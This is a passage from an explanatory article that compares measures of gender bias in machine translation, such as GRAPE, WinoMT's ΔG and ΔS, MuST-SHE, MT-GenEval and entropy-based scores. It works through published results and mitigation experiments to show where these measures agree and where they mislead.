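The coefficient measures how closely the points for the jobs follow a rising straight line. It doesn't depend on how high the line is or how steeply it rises, so it can't show whether women are visible or how large the stereotype gap is.

For most jobs, employment figures and stereotypes favor the same gender, so employment figures alone can't show whether a system's choices reflect accuracy or stereotyping. Jobs in which employment and beliefs disagree would help to separate the two explanations. Farkas and Németh found a few in Hungary, such as shoemakers. If a system's choices followed employment in those cases, accuracy would be the better explanation, and if they followed beliefs, stereotyping would be.

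### A score with unequal room for women and men

GRAPE keeps the level that a correlation discards, but dividing by the reference makes it lopsided. The score can't fall below −1, and the highest possible value, reached when a system always uses the form, is

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}} - 1.$$

When the reference is equal shares, the score can't exceed 1 for either gender. With workforce shares, the limit is higher for the gender that is rarer in a job. Women are 96.5% of Basque housekeepers, so the masculine score for housekeepers can reach 1/0.035 − 1, or 27.6, while the feminine score can't exceed 1/0.965 − 1, or 0.04.

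Murillo and colleagues list five jobs that are held mostly by women but had very high masculine scores across all the systems. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their Spanish figures.

| Job | Women in the workforce | Masculine score | Highest possible score | Implied masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 27.6 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 12.7 | 98% |
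| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 93% |
| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 6.6 | over 100% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 95% |

The score for cashiers is higher than the maximum, so either the score or the workforce figure must be wrong. Among the other four jobs, housekeepers have by far the highest score, even though the systems translated them as masculine least often. Their score is high because so few housekeepers are men. Measured as a simple difference from the workforce share, the skew is larger for tailors (about 91 percentage points) than for housekeepers (82).

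The opposite problem affects nurses, the only job that several systems consistently translated as mostly feminine. The feminine score for nurses was 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French, which Murillo and colleagues call a very weak overrepresentation compared with the masculine scores. They don't give the share of women among Basque nurses, but a score of 0.18 requires it to be at most about 85% (1/1.18 = 0.847).

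Women made up 84.3% of Spain's registered nurses in 2025, according to the *Estadística de Profesionales Sanitarios Colegiados* from the Spanish statistics office (INE). If the Basque figure is the same, the feminine score for nurses can't exceed 0.19. The "weak" scores would then mean that about 99% of nurses were feminine in Spanish and 98% in French. If women were only 75% of nurses in the Basque data, a score of 0.18 would correspond to a feminine share of 88.5%. That share is still high, but the score would be well below its maximum of 0.33.

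The lopsidedness also affects how often high scores occur. Murillo and colleagues found only ten cases with a feminine score above 1 and attributed most of them to mistranslations or ambiguous words. But a feminine score can exceed 1 only in jobs where women are less than half of the workforce, so nurses, housekeepers and receptionists could not have been among the ten, however strongly a system feminised them.

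Farkas and Németh's bias score has the same weakness. When a system uses the minority's pronoun, the score is $1/x - 2$, where $x$ is the minority's share of the workforce. Their highest score, 173, is therefore for a job in which more than 99% of workers have the same gender. A single "she" produces a very high score in a trade with almost no women, so the Hungarian building industry had the highest average bias of any sector, and it was against men, even though most of Google Translate's errors affected jobs dominated by women.

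Subtracting the reference share from the system's share, instead of dividing by it, would make the two genders' scores equal and opposite. The scores would still be limited, since the share of feminine forms for a job that is 84% female can exceed the workforce share by only 16 points. Printing the system's share beside the reference share for each job would show readers both the difference and how much larger it could have been.

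## What do the measures show when the source states the person's gender?

When the source text states a person's gender, it determines the correct gender in the translation, so researchers don't need a benchmark such as equal shares, a census or a survey. A system may translate women as men whatever their jobs, or it may make mistakes mainly when a person's job goes against the stereotype. WinoMT, the test set by Stanovsky and colleagues, has a score for each of these patterns.

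### How WinoMT works

Each of WinoMT's 3,888 English sentences mentions two people, and a pronoun refers to one of them. In one example, a janitor dislikes a baker because "she" always messes up the kitchen, so the baker is a woman. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and a neutral "they" in 240. The set includes 1,584 pro-stereotypical and 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences.

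The system under test translates every sentence. An alignment program then matches the English words to the translated ones to locate the translation of "baker", and a grammar tool for the target language identifies whether that word is masculine or feminine. Researchers compare the result with the English pronoun, so they don't need a human translation of each sentence.

To check the procedure, Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers judge 100 translations for each combination of system and language. The speakers agreed with the program in 87% of cases on average, and with each other in 90%. Some of the program's errors come from words whose written form doesn't show gender. The masculine and feminine Hebrew words for "baker" look identical without vowel marks, and the French and Italian article *l'* serves both genders.

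WinoMT scores only the noun and the words that show its gender. Google Translate rendered a female baker in Spanish as the masculine *el panadero* but kept the pronoun *ella* ("she"). *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) gives a German example in which a female developer became masculine and the later "she" became *er* ("he"). WinoMT counts one error in each translation, although only the Spanish one still shows that the person is a woman.

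### Three scores

Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translation keeps the person's gender. Sentences with "they" seem to count as errors, since the overall accuracies that Manna and colleagues report for Italian only add up that way. If so, a perfect system for Italian would reach about 94%, and one that translated everyone as masculine would reach 47%.

The other two scores, $\Delta G$ (men minus women) and $\Delta S$ (pro-stereotypical minus anti-stereotypical), use a measure called $F_1$. For masculine forms, the precision $P$ is the share of people made masculine who really are men, and the recall $R$ is the share of men made masculine. Then

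$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$\Delta G$ is a gap in performance, not a count. If a text mentions 90 men and 10 women, a perfect system produces nine times as many masculine forms as feminine ones, but its $\Delta G$ is zero.

Stanovsky and colleagues calculate $\Delta S$ from $F_1$ scores, while Saunders and Byrne define it as a difference in accuracy. Small differences in $\Delta S$ between papers may therefore come from the formula.

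Suppose a test has equal numbers of men and women, half of each in pro-stereotypical jobs, and no neutral sentences. A system that translates everyone as masculine gets all the men right, so its masculine recall is 100%, but only half of its masculine forms are correct. Its masculine $F_1$ is therefore $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or 67%. Its feminine $F_1$ is zero because it gets no women right, so its $\Delta G$ is 67. It is correct in half of the pro-stereotypical sentences and half of the anti-stereotypical ones, so its $\Delta S$ is zero.

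A system that relies only on stereotypes gets every pro-stereotypical sentence right and every anti-stereotypical one wrong, which gives a $\Delta S$ of 100. It fails equally often for men and women, so its $\Delta G$ is zero.

| System | Accuracy | $\Delta G$ | $\Delta S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 |
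| Always right | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first two systems ignore the pronoun and have the same accuracy, but each gets a perfect result on one of the other two scores. The coin toss gets a perfect result on both, so neither score means much without the accuracy.

A simple model connects $\Delta S$ with the stereotype gap. Suppose a system follows the pronoun in a fraction $c$ of sentences. In the rest it ignores the pronoun and uses feminine forms with frequency $a$ in women's jobs and $b$ in men's jobs. With $\Delta S$ calculated from accuracy,

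$$\Delta S = (1-c)(a-b).$$

The second factor is the stereotype gap. A low $\Delta S$ can therefore mean that the system uses the pronouns, that it has weak stereotypes, or that it translates nearly everyone as masculine. If a system ignores the pronoun half the time, and in those cases translates 60% of people in women's jobs and 2% of people in men's jobs as feminine, its $\Delta S$ is 29. With shares of 2% and 0%, it would be 1. The overall feminine share limits the stereotype gap here too.

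### The effect of the neutral sentences

Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, point out that the sentences with "they" can distort $\Delta G$. Two systems could translate every "he" and "she" sentence in WinoMT correctly but differ on the 240 neutral sentences. If the first makes the people in all of them masculine, the extra masculine forms lower its masculine precision to 1,826/2,066, or 88%, and its $\Delta G$ is about −6. This looks like a skew in favour of women, although the system always defaults to the masculine when the gender is neutral. If the second makes the people in half of them feminine, its $\Delta G$ is almost exactly zero.

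Choubey and colleagues propose $\Delta R$, the difference in recall between men and women, as an additional score. It ignores the neutral sentences, so it is zero for both of these systems. That removes the misleading minus sign, but $\Delta R$ also can't detect the first system's masculine default, which has to be checked separately on the neutral sentences.

### Opposite rankings in the 2019 results

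Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems in eight languages. The table shows their results for French and German.

| System and target language | Accuracy | $\Delta G$ | $\Delta S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Amazon, French | 55.2% | 17.7 | 24.9 |
| Microsoft, French | 44.7% | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| SYSTRAN, French | 45.0% | 44.0 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
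| Amazon, German | 62.4% | 12.0 | 16.7 |
| Google, German | 59.4% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| SYSTRAN, German | 48.6% | 34.5 | 10.3 |

In French, Google has the smallest gap between men and women, and SYSTRAN has the largest. But SYSTRAN is the best of the four by $\Delta S$, with about a third of Google's score. In German, Microsoft does equally well on men and women but has the highest $\Delta S$. The two measures sometimes agree, as in French, where Microsoft does badly on both.

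Amazon had no Ukrainian system, which leaves 31 combinations of system and language. Across these, the correlation between $\Delta G$ and $\Delta S$ is −0.70. Part of this correlation comes from differences between languages. For example, the Hebrew results all combine a fairly low $\Delta G$ with a high $\Delta S$, and the Russian results show the opposite. But the pattern also appears within languages. In six of the eight, SYSTRAN has both the highest $\Delta G$ and the lowest $\Delta S$, and in five of those six it also has the lowest accuracy. Someone who chose the system with the lowest $\Delta S$ would usually have picked the one that made the most gender mistakes.

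Comparing accuracy across languages is also risky because WinoMT counts an error whenever the grammar tool can't identify a gender, which probably happens more often in some languages than in others. This may partly explain why every system's accuracy in Italian, Russian and Ukrainian was below the 47% that a system could reach by translating everyone as masculine.

Stanovsky and colleagues also showed that stereotypical adjectives can raise accuracy. They added "pretty" before women's job titles and "handsome" before men's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. Google Translate had rendered "the baker" as the masculine *el panadero*, even though a pronoun in the source identified her as a woman. When "pretty" was added, the translation became the feminine *la panadera bonita*.

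### Counting forms in a test of accuracy

Saunders and Byrne warn that $\Delta S$ can be misleading for systems with low accuracy. They trained three translation systems, and the Spanish one had a $\Delta S$ of only 2.0, compared with 15.0 to 23.2 for the commercial systems. It had produced more than six masculine forms for every feminine one, so it was right about half the time in both kinds of sentence.

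They therefore also report the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, which should be close to 1 because WinoMT has almost equal numbers of men and women. The last column of the table shows the feminine share, $1/(1+r)$, for each ratio $r$.

| Target language | Accuracy | $\Delta G$ | $\Delta S$ | Masculine-to-feminine ratio | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 49.6% | 36.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 14% |
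| German | 60.1% | 18.6 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Hebrew | 51.3% | 15.1 | 26.4 | 2.2 | 31% |

The more feminine forms a system produced, the higher its $\Delta S$. Three systems trained on different texts can't establish a rule, but the relationship has the same direction as in the 2019 results.

The ratio is a frequency count. It correlates strongly with $\Delta G$, and Saunders and Byrne find it easier to interpret. Like other counts, however, it can fail to reveal stereotyping, since a system that always follows the stereotype would have a perfect ratio of 1. Saunders and Byrne recommend reading $\Delta S$ together with $\Delta G$ and the ratio, because a very high or very low ratio makes $\Delta S$ less informative.

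Accuracy can also mislead, because WinoMT checks only the person the pronoun refers to. A system can therefore score well by giving both people in the sentence that person's gender. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, created a second set of labels to check the other person. One kind of extra training raised German accuracy from 60.1% to 82.3%, but it also made the other person's gender match the pronoun 27.4 percentage points more often. The system had learned to apply the pronoun's gender throughout the sentence rather than work out whom the pronoun referred to.

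### Are outright errors a clearer target?

Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, argue that researchers should measure bias by counting gender errors rather than by studying how systems choose a gender when the source gives none. Translating "nurse" as feminine in "My nurse is a good father" is wrong. In their view, such mistakes are "not forgivable", which makes the task much clearer.

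Renduchintala and Williams consider only a handful of WinoMT's sentences truly unambiguous. Their standard is strict, because earlier researchers had found that people agree about 95% of the time on whom the pronouns in these sentences refer to. But readers often have to work this out from the situation, as in the messy kitchen example. Renduchintala and Williams wanted sentences whose grammar allows only one reading, so they wrote grammar rules that combine jobs with words such as "father", "sister" and "herself", and used them to generate up to 1.8 million sentences.

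Four open translation models translated the sentences from English into 20 languages. The highest accuracy was 74%, for Portuguese, and accuracy for Urdu never exceeded 44%. The strongest model, the larger version of M2M-100 tested, usually gave the correct gender for only around 40% of the women.

Each job also had a stereotype label, so the researchers could calculate how much accuracy for men fell when their jobs were stereotyped as female rather than male, and how much accuracy for women fell in the reverse case. The average of these two drops is $\Delta S$ as Saunders and Byrne define it. For the larger M2M-100 model in German, accuracy dropped 13 points for men and 31 for women, an average of 22. In Hebrew, it dropped 28 points for women and didn't drop for men. The drop was larger for women in all 20 languages with this model, but not in every language with the other models.

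Renduchintala and Williams attribute the difference to androcentrism, the habit of treating men as the norm and women as the exception. A masculine default could also produce it directly. If a model hardly ever uses feminine forms in sentences about men, the job can have little effect on how accurately it translates those sentences. The job can have more effect in sentences about women because the model uses feminine forms more often there.

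To separate a masculine default from job stereotypes, the researchers tested invented jobs such as "farper" and "plumbervist". The model still did better when the sentence was about a man, which suggests a masculine default that doesn't depend on any particular job. But the invented words are blends of real ones, so they may not be entirely neutral. In the researchers' charts, which seem to be sorted by accuracy, "nurson" comes first for women and last for men.

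When the source states the person's gender, nobody has to choose a reference distribution, which is a clear advantage over tests with ambiguous input. But this approach leaves out every sentence that doesn't state a gender, and those may be common. In the three collections of training text that Saunders and Byrne used, only 11% to 12% of the English sentences contained a word such as "he" or "woman". Many of the others presumably mention no people. In the rest, a system can make every nurse feminine and every engineer masculine without making an error.

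A system could get a perfect score by following every pronoun and still go entirely by stereotype when the source has no pronoun. Stanovsky and colleagues' $\Delta S$ would be zero for that system, because $\Delta S$ detects stereotypes only when they are strong enough to override the stated gender.

Some translations counted as errors are acceptable. Renduchintala and Williams note that some French-speaking women prefer the masculine form of their job title because they find it more prestigious. In Russian, the feminine counterpart of the masculine noun *vrach* ("doctor") is considered rude, so speakers use *vrach* for women too. A test that requires a feminine noun would mark this polite translation as wrong. Their test also covers only women and men, partly because the models couldn't translate sentences about non-binary people with reasonable accuracy.

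### Sentences that people actually wrote

Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues object in *Gender in Danger?* (2020) that artificial test sentences are too uniform and may produce misleading results. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem and add that developers could easily tune a system to their test.

Bentivogli and colleagues built MuST-SHE from recordings and transcripts of TED talks, with 1,062 English–Italian and 1,074 English–French examples. For each correct translation, they made a wrong version by switching every word that marks the relevant gender to the opposite form. The Italian for "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* if a woman is speaking, and the wrong version has *nato* and *cresciuto*. A system's output should be closer to the correct version than to the wrong one. Because the two versions differ only in gender, other translation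 mistakes affect both comparisons almost equally.

The test was designed mainly for systems that translate speech, and in about half of the examples only the speaker's voice indicates their gender. For a system that receives only the transcript, "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" is gender-ambiguous. The other examples contain a clue such as "she", "mom" or a name.

MuST-SHE includes adjectives and verbs that lists of jobs would miss, but it gives every word equal weight, so an error in "born" counts as much as one in "engineer". Its examples have roughly equal numbers of feminine and masculine forms, so they can show whether a system does worse for women, but not whether it does worse for women in stereotypically male jobs, because they have no stereotype labels.

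*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences from Wikipedia to test translation into eight languages. Annotators rewrote each sentence to change the gender of everyone in it, so a girl educated by dour nuns became a boy educated by dour monks. Translators then wrote a reference translation of each version. The test has 300 such pairs, or 600 sentences.

A translation fails if it contains any word that appears only in the reference for the opposite gender. A pair passes only if both translations pass, so a system that translates everyone as masculine should get almost no pairs right, whereas it would get half of the sentences right if they were scored separately. A translation that leaves out the person passes because it contains no wrong word, but WinoMT would count it as an error.

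Currey and colleagues also calculate a quality gap by subtracting the BLEU score for the feminine sentences from the score for the masculine ones. BLEU is a standard score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Since the content is otherwise the same, a gap means that the translations are worse overall for one gender, possibly in ways unrelated to word endings. They found that general translation quality depended on gender.

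A separate part of MT-GenEval does have stereotype labels. Each of its 1,100 sentences is about someone with a particular job, such as a librarian, whose gender is clear only from the preceding sentences. The jobs are stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, with equal numbers of women and men in each group. Researchers can use this part to calculate something like $\Delta S$ from real text. It also tests whether a system uses context, because a system that translates each sentence separately can only guess the person's gender.

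Realistic sentences make the scoring harder to check. On these 1,100 sentences, the automatic scores agreed reasonably well with professional translators, with $F_1$ scores from 0.80 for Hindi to 0.89 for Spanish. On the rewritten pairs, the human judges disagreed with each other too often for a meaningful comparison.

### Comparing errors with defaults

Manna and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same jobs and sentences. They first ran WinoMT from English into Italian. They then replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and measured how often each model still chose a masculine or feminine form, leaving out translations with no detectable gender. They call these shares the model's Prior Bias. The shares given earlier under frequency counts for Llama 2, TowerBase and TowerInstruct come from this second test.

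Llama 2 translated 14.7% of people as feminine when the sentence had "they" and 23.3% when it had "she". For TowerInstruct, the figures were 24.8% and 52.0%. "She" therefore added at least 8.6 percentage points in Llama 2 and 27.2 in TowerInstruct, and probably more, because undetected genders count as errors in the figures for "she". Llama 2's errors came from both a strong masculine default and a weak response to the pronoun.

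The next table shows accuracy for each combination of gender and job, with an older translation model, mBART, for comparison. The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, compare men with women and pro-stereotypical with anti-stereotypical sentences, as $\Delta G$ and $\Delta S$ do.

| Model | Men in men's jobs | Women in men's jobs | Men in women's jobs | Women in women's jobs | Men minus women (points) | Pro minus anti (points) |
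|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90.2% | 9.9% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 57.5 | 24.7 |
| TowerBase | 88.5% | 8.4% | 64.7% | 41.9% | 55.8 | 28.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 86.5% | 40.9% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 20.9 | 26.2 |
| mBART | 92.2% | 35.9% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 36.7 | 22.6 |

TowerInstruct's gap between men and women is less than half of Llama 2's, but its stereotype score is slightly higher. One reason is that its gains and losses on anti-stereotypical sentences partly cancel out. Its accuracy for women in men's jobs, such as engineers and mechanics, is four times Llama 2's, a gain of 31 points, while its accuracy for men in women's jobs is 12 points lower. The stereotype score alone doesn't show the improvement for women in men's jobs.

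Manna and colleagues also report Minimal Pair Accuracy, the share of sentence pairs in which a model gets both the "he" version and the "she" version right. A model that always uses masculine forms or always follows the stereotype scores zero, because it uses the same gender both times. Choosing the gender at random would score 25%. Llama 2 scored 13.1%, TowerBase 12.3%, TowerInstruct 36.7% and mBART 38.5%.

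For Llama 2, 73% of the successful pairs involved women's jobs. The two groups of jobs are about the same size, so the model succeeded with about 19% of the pairs involving women's jobs and 7% of those involving men's jobs. TowerInstruct's rates were almost equal, at about 37% and 36%. Manna and colleagues see this as a move away from the masculine default and towards using the pronoun.

TowerInstruct followed the pronoun much more often than Llama 2 did, which on its own should have reduced the difference between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The difference stayed about the same, so the formula $(1-c)(a-b)$ suggests that TowerInstruct relied more on the job in the sentences where it ignored the pronoun, and its stereotypes were not necessarily weaker. A weaker masculine default would have made this possible. The inference is rough because the formula assumes that models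 respond equally to "he" and "she", which real models don't.

Researchers could test this explanation directly by calculating Prior Bias separately for women's and men's jobs, but Manna and colleagues give only a single share for each model.

### Is a system unsure when it should be?

These tests all look at one translation of each sentence, so they don't show how confident the model was in its choice. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* that an unbiased model should be confident when the source states a gender and less confident when it doesn't.

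They drew 128 random translations of each sentence from a model and measured how much these differed. Their main measure is a form of entropy,

$$H = -\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y'}\, S(y,y')\right],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are random translations and $S$ is their similarity, from 0 to 1. If all the translations are identical, $H$ is zero. More variety makes it higher. They then compared gendered and ambiguous versions of the same WinoMT sentences:

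$$\Delta H = \frac{H_{\text{gendered}} - H_{\text{ambiguous}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H_{\text{gendered}} + H_{\text{ambiguous}}\right)}.$$

A negative value is the desired result, because it means that the model was less certain when the gender was open.

The table shows results for two older translation models and Tower+, a more recent language model. The last column is calculated from the two before it. For Tower+, the published values (−0.74 in French and −0.48 in Russian) appear to be differences that were not divided by the average.

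| Model and target language | Gender accuracy | $H$, gendered | $H$, ambiguous | $\Delta H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT, French | 64.3% | 1.79 | 1.43 | 0.22 |
| M2M100, French | 61.7% | 3.22 | 2.78 | 0.15 |
| Tower+, French | 75.8% | 2.72 | 3.46 | −0.24 |
| OPUS-MT, Russian | 48.6% | 1.56 | 1.68 | −0.07 |
| M2M100, Russian | 48.5% | 1.83 | 2.29 | −0.22 |
| Tower+, Russian | 51.4% | 3.15 | 3.63 | −0.14 |

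In French, the two older models were more certain when the gender was open than when the sentence stated it. In Russian, they were more certain when the sentence stated the gender, as hoped, but their accuracy was much lower than in French. A model can therefore do fairly well on stated genders and still be too certain when the gender is open. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that Tower+ had the desired negative values in every language and concluded that better models seem less biased. By their formula, however, M2M100 did better than Tower+ in Russian.

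In one sentence, a mechanic calls to say that a repair is complete. When the sentence used "she", OPUS-MT made the mechanic feminine in 43 of its 128 Spanish translations. When it used "he" or "they", the mechanic was masculine in every translation. Leaving the gender open therefore had the same effect as specifying a man, while "she" made the model's choice of gender less certain.

In an earlier version of the study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) examined which clues affect how much the translations vary. The translations generally varied less with masculine clues and more with feminine ones. Adding a first name that matched the pronoun, as in "the mechanic Anne", often changed the results, even though the pronoun had already settled the gender.

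Entropy works whether or not the source states a gender, and it needs no reference distribution. But it also measures differences unrelated to gender. In Ukrainian, OPUS-MT made every mechanic masculine, whether the source used "he" or "they", yet the entropies were 2.41 and 2.38, so the variety must have come from other words. Comparing versions of the same sentence removes some of this noise, but probably not all.

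The entropy score also doesn't show which gender a model prefers for mechanics. If every Spanish translation of the ambiguous sentence had made the mechanic a woman, the entropy could have been just as low. To find out which gender the model prefers, researchers still have to count the feminine forms among the 128 translations.

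## What happens to each measure when a system is corrected or avoids gender?

Developers can reduce gender errors by making a system follow the pronouns in the source more often, or by making it use feminine forms more often regardless of the source. The first change should lower both $\Delta G$ (men's advantage over women) and $\Delta S$ (the advantage of pro-stereotypical sentences). The second can lower $\Delta G$ while raising $\Delta S$, if the extra feminine forms go mostly to nurses and hairdressers. Experiments have produced both results.

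### Further training on balanced sentences

Saunders and Byrne trained each of their German, Spanish and Hebrew systems further on 388 short sentences. They put 194 jobs into both "The [job] finished his work" and "The [job] finished her work", so that only the pronoun shows whether the masculine or feminine form is correct. They stopped training when general translation quality had dropped by 5% on a separate set of texts. The table gives the WinoMT scores before and after, with feminine shares calculated from the ratios of masculine to feminine forms.

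| Target language | Accuracy | $\Delta G$ | $\Delta S$ | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 60.1% → 78.3% | 18.6 → −0.7 | 13.4 → 6.5 | 23% → 43% |
| Spanish | 49.6% → 68.6% | 36.7 → 5.2 | 2.0 → −8.7 | 14% → 34% |
| Hebrew | 51.3% → 65.7% | 15.1 → −3.3 | 26.4 → 20.2 | 31% → 53% |

In German and Hebrew, both scores moved towards zero, although in Hebrew most of the stereotype effect remained. The Spanish $\Delta S$ moved away from zero, although Saunders and Byrne describe the improvement as consistent across all scores and languages. Its original value of 2.0 was low only because the system translated nearly everyone as masculine. After the training, the system did better on anti-stereotypical sentences than on pro-stereotypical ones. It still produced almost twice as many masculine forms as feminine ones, so most of its remaining errors were presumably masculine forms used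 for women. These errors must have been more common in women's jobs than in men's, but Saunders and Byrne don't explain why.

In one experiment in the same paper, the two scores moved in opposite directions in every language. Saunders and Byrne trained the systems further on an unbalanced set of ordinary sentences containing words such as "he" or "woman". They paired these sentences with either the existing translations from the training text or translations that the systems had produced.

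| Target language | Score | Before | Existing translations | Systems' own translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | $\Delta G$ | 18.6 | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| | $\Delta S$ | 13.4 | 15.6 | 13.9 |
| Spanish | $\Delta G$ | 36.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| | $\Delta S$ | 2.0 | 10.8 | −4.8 |
| Hebrew | $\Delta G$ | 15.1 | 12.2 | 23.0 |
| | $\Delta S$ | 26.4 | 31.7 | 20.9 |

Training on the existing translations lowered $\Delta G$ and raised $\Delta S$ in all three languages. Saunders and Byrne suggest that these sentences improved the handling of gender in general but also emphasised stereotypical roles. Training on the systems' own translations gave a higher $\Delta G$ and a lower $\Delta S$ than training on the existing ones, because the systems had learned from their own masculine default. In Hebrew, it lowered accuracy from 51.3% to 48.7%, yet $\Delta S$ improved by more than five points.

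The balanced template also lowered general translation quality by one or two BLEU points. To avoid this, Saunders and Byrne kept each original translation, listed every version of it with different gender endings, and let the retrained system choose among them. The procedure also works on other companies' translations. Microsoft's German system already had a $\Delta G$ of zero, and the procedure moved it to −3.0, so by that measure the system had nothing to fix and then became slightly worse. But the procedure also cut $\Delta S$ from 30.2 to 4.0 and raised accuracy from 74.1% to 82.0%.

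### Swapping the gender in real sentences

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) replaced the template with sentences from their systems' training text. They chose sentences with one job title and one gendered pronoun and made a copy of each with the opposite gender. They swapped only the pronoun in the English, and used software to change the noun and the words that agree with it in the translation, so that *Le soldat allemand est très content* ("The German soldier is very happy") became *La soldate allemande est très contente*. They then trained each system further on both versions.

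| Target language | Pro-stereotypical accuracy | Anti-stereotypical accuracy | $\Delta G$ | $\Delta S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 69.9% → 92.3% | 52.0% → 75.4% | 18.3 → −4.4 | 17.9 → 16.9 |
| French | 71.9% → 86.0% | 41.4% → 64.0% | 10.3 → −7.6 | 30.8 → 22.0 |
| Italian | 51.8% → 64.8% | 34.9% → 56.6% | 32.2 → 4.4 | 16.9 → 8.2 |

In Spanish, men's advantage disappeared, but $\Delta S$ hardly changed because accuracy rose by 22 or 23 points on both pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The remaining errors were more closely tied to stereotypes than before. The system originally made about 1.6 times as many errors on anti-stereotypical sentences as on pro-stereotypical ones, and after the training it made 3.2 times as many. The negative values of $\Delta G$ don't necessarily mean that the systems now favoured women, since masculine translations of "they" can produce values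 of that size by themselves.

Part of the gain in accuracy may also be misleading. In one WinoMT sentence, a hairdresser shouts at a driver because "she" crashed the car. After training on the swapped sentences together with other data, the French system made both the driver and the hairdresser feminine, and translated "she" as *il* ("he"). WinoMT counts this as correct because the driver is feminine. In all three languages, both nouns often took the pronoun's gender, as Saunders, Sallis and Byrne had found in German. Naik and colleagues trace the wrong *il* to training pairs in which the English pronoun had changed gender but the French one had not.

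These experiments tested only stated genders, so the feminine share and the stereotype gap on ambiguous input could have changed in either direction.

### More women at each stage of training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tracked a language model's gender choices through its training. They did not test translation. They asked OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to write short English stories about people in 15 jobs. The prompts did not specify gender, and a second model identified the gender in each story.

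The researchers tested the model after its initial training on large amounts of text and after each of three later stages. It learned first from examples of instructions and answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times as high after these stages as after the initial training. Women made up a larger share of the characters than of American workers in the same jobs, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

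The differences between jobs were much larger than those between stages. Across all stages, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, but only 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If half of the artists were women, 89% of the secretaries and 0.6% of the carpenters would be women. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the later training made women more common across jobs, but the initial model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

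Their statistical model assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor for every job, so it can't show whether the stereotype gap grew. The same factor can widen or narrow the gap, depending on the starting shares. If women are 50% of the characters in one job and 2% in another, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises these shares to 76% and 6%, widening the gap from 48 to 70 points. If the shares start at 90% and 30%, the same factor raises them to 97% and 57%, narrowing the gap from 60 to 39 points.

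The first increase is also partly uncertain because the researchers worded the prompt differently for the initial model, which can't follow instructions. The later stages shared a prompt, but the confidence intervals for their odds overlap. The training text doesn't explain the rise. In the examples for the first of the later stages, words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 jobs were associated with men.

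### Two translations instead of one

Some systems avoid choosing between feminine and masculine. Until December 2018, Google Translate gave a single translation, masculine for "doctor" and feminine for "nurse" (Price, 2018, *Google Translate Now Offers Gender-Specific Translations in Some Languages*). It then began to show both forms for some inputs. For example, the Turkish *o bir doktor* produced both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". According to Firstpost, the feature at first covered single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and full sentences only from Turkish into English.

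In June 2026, Google's help page still described the feature as available for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer. It doesn't work with all Google Translate options. The two forms are listed alphabetically by label, so "feminine" comes first in English.

When a system shows both a feminine and a masculine translation, a researcher could count the pair as half feminine and half masculine, count only the form shown first, or put pairs in a separate category. Under the first rule, a system that always shows both forms has a feminine share of 50% and a stereotype gap of zero. Under the second, an English interface that always shows both has a feminine share of 100%, because it lists the forms alphabetically and "feminine" comes before "masculine".

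Counting each pair as half feminine can hide a system's remaining stereotypes when only some inputs produce pairs. Suppose a system gives feminine translations for 60% of women's jobs and 2% of men's jobs, a gap of 58 points. Its developers then add pairs for half the jobs in each group and change nothing else. The feminine shares become 55% and 26%, so the gap falls to 29 points. But the gap is still 58 points among jobs that get a single translation. Reporting pairs and single translations separately would show both the added pairs and the unchanged gap.

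Older counts may no longer describe Google Translate's single translations. Google announced in December 2025 that it had upgraded the service with its Gemini language models, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*.

### How researchers score neutral translations

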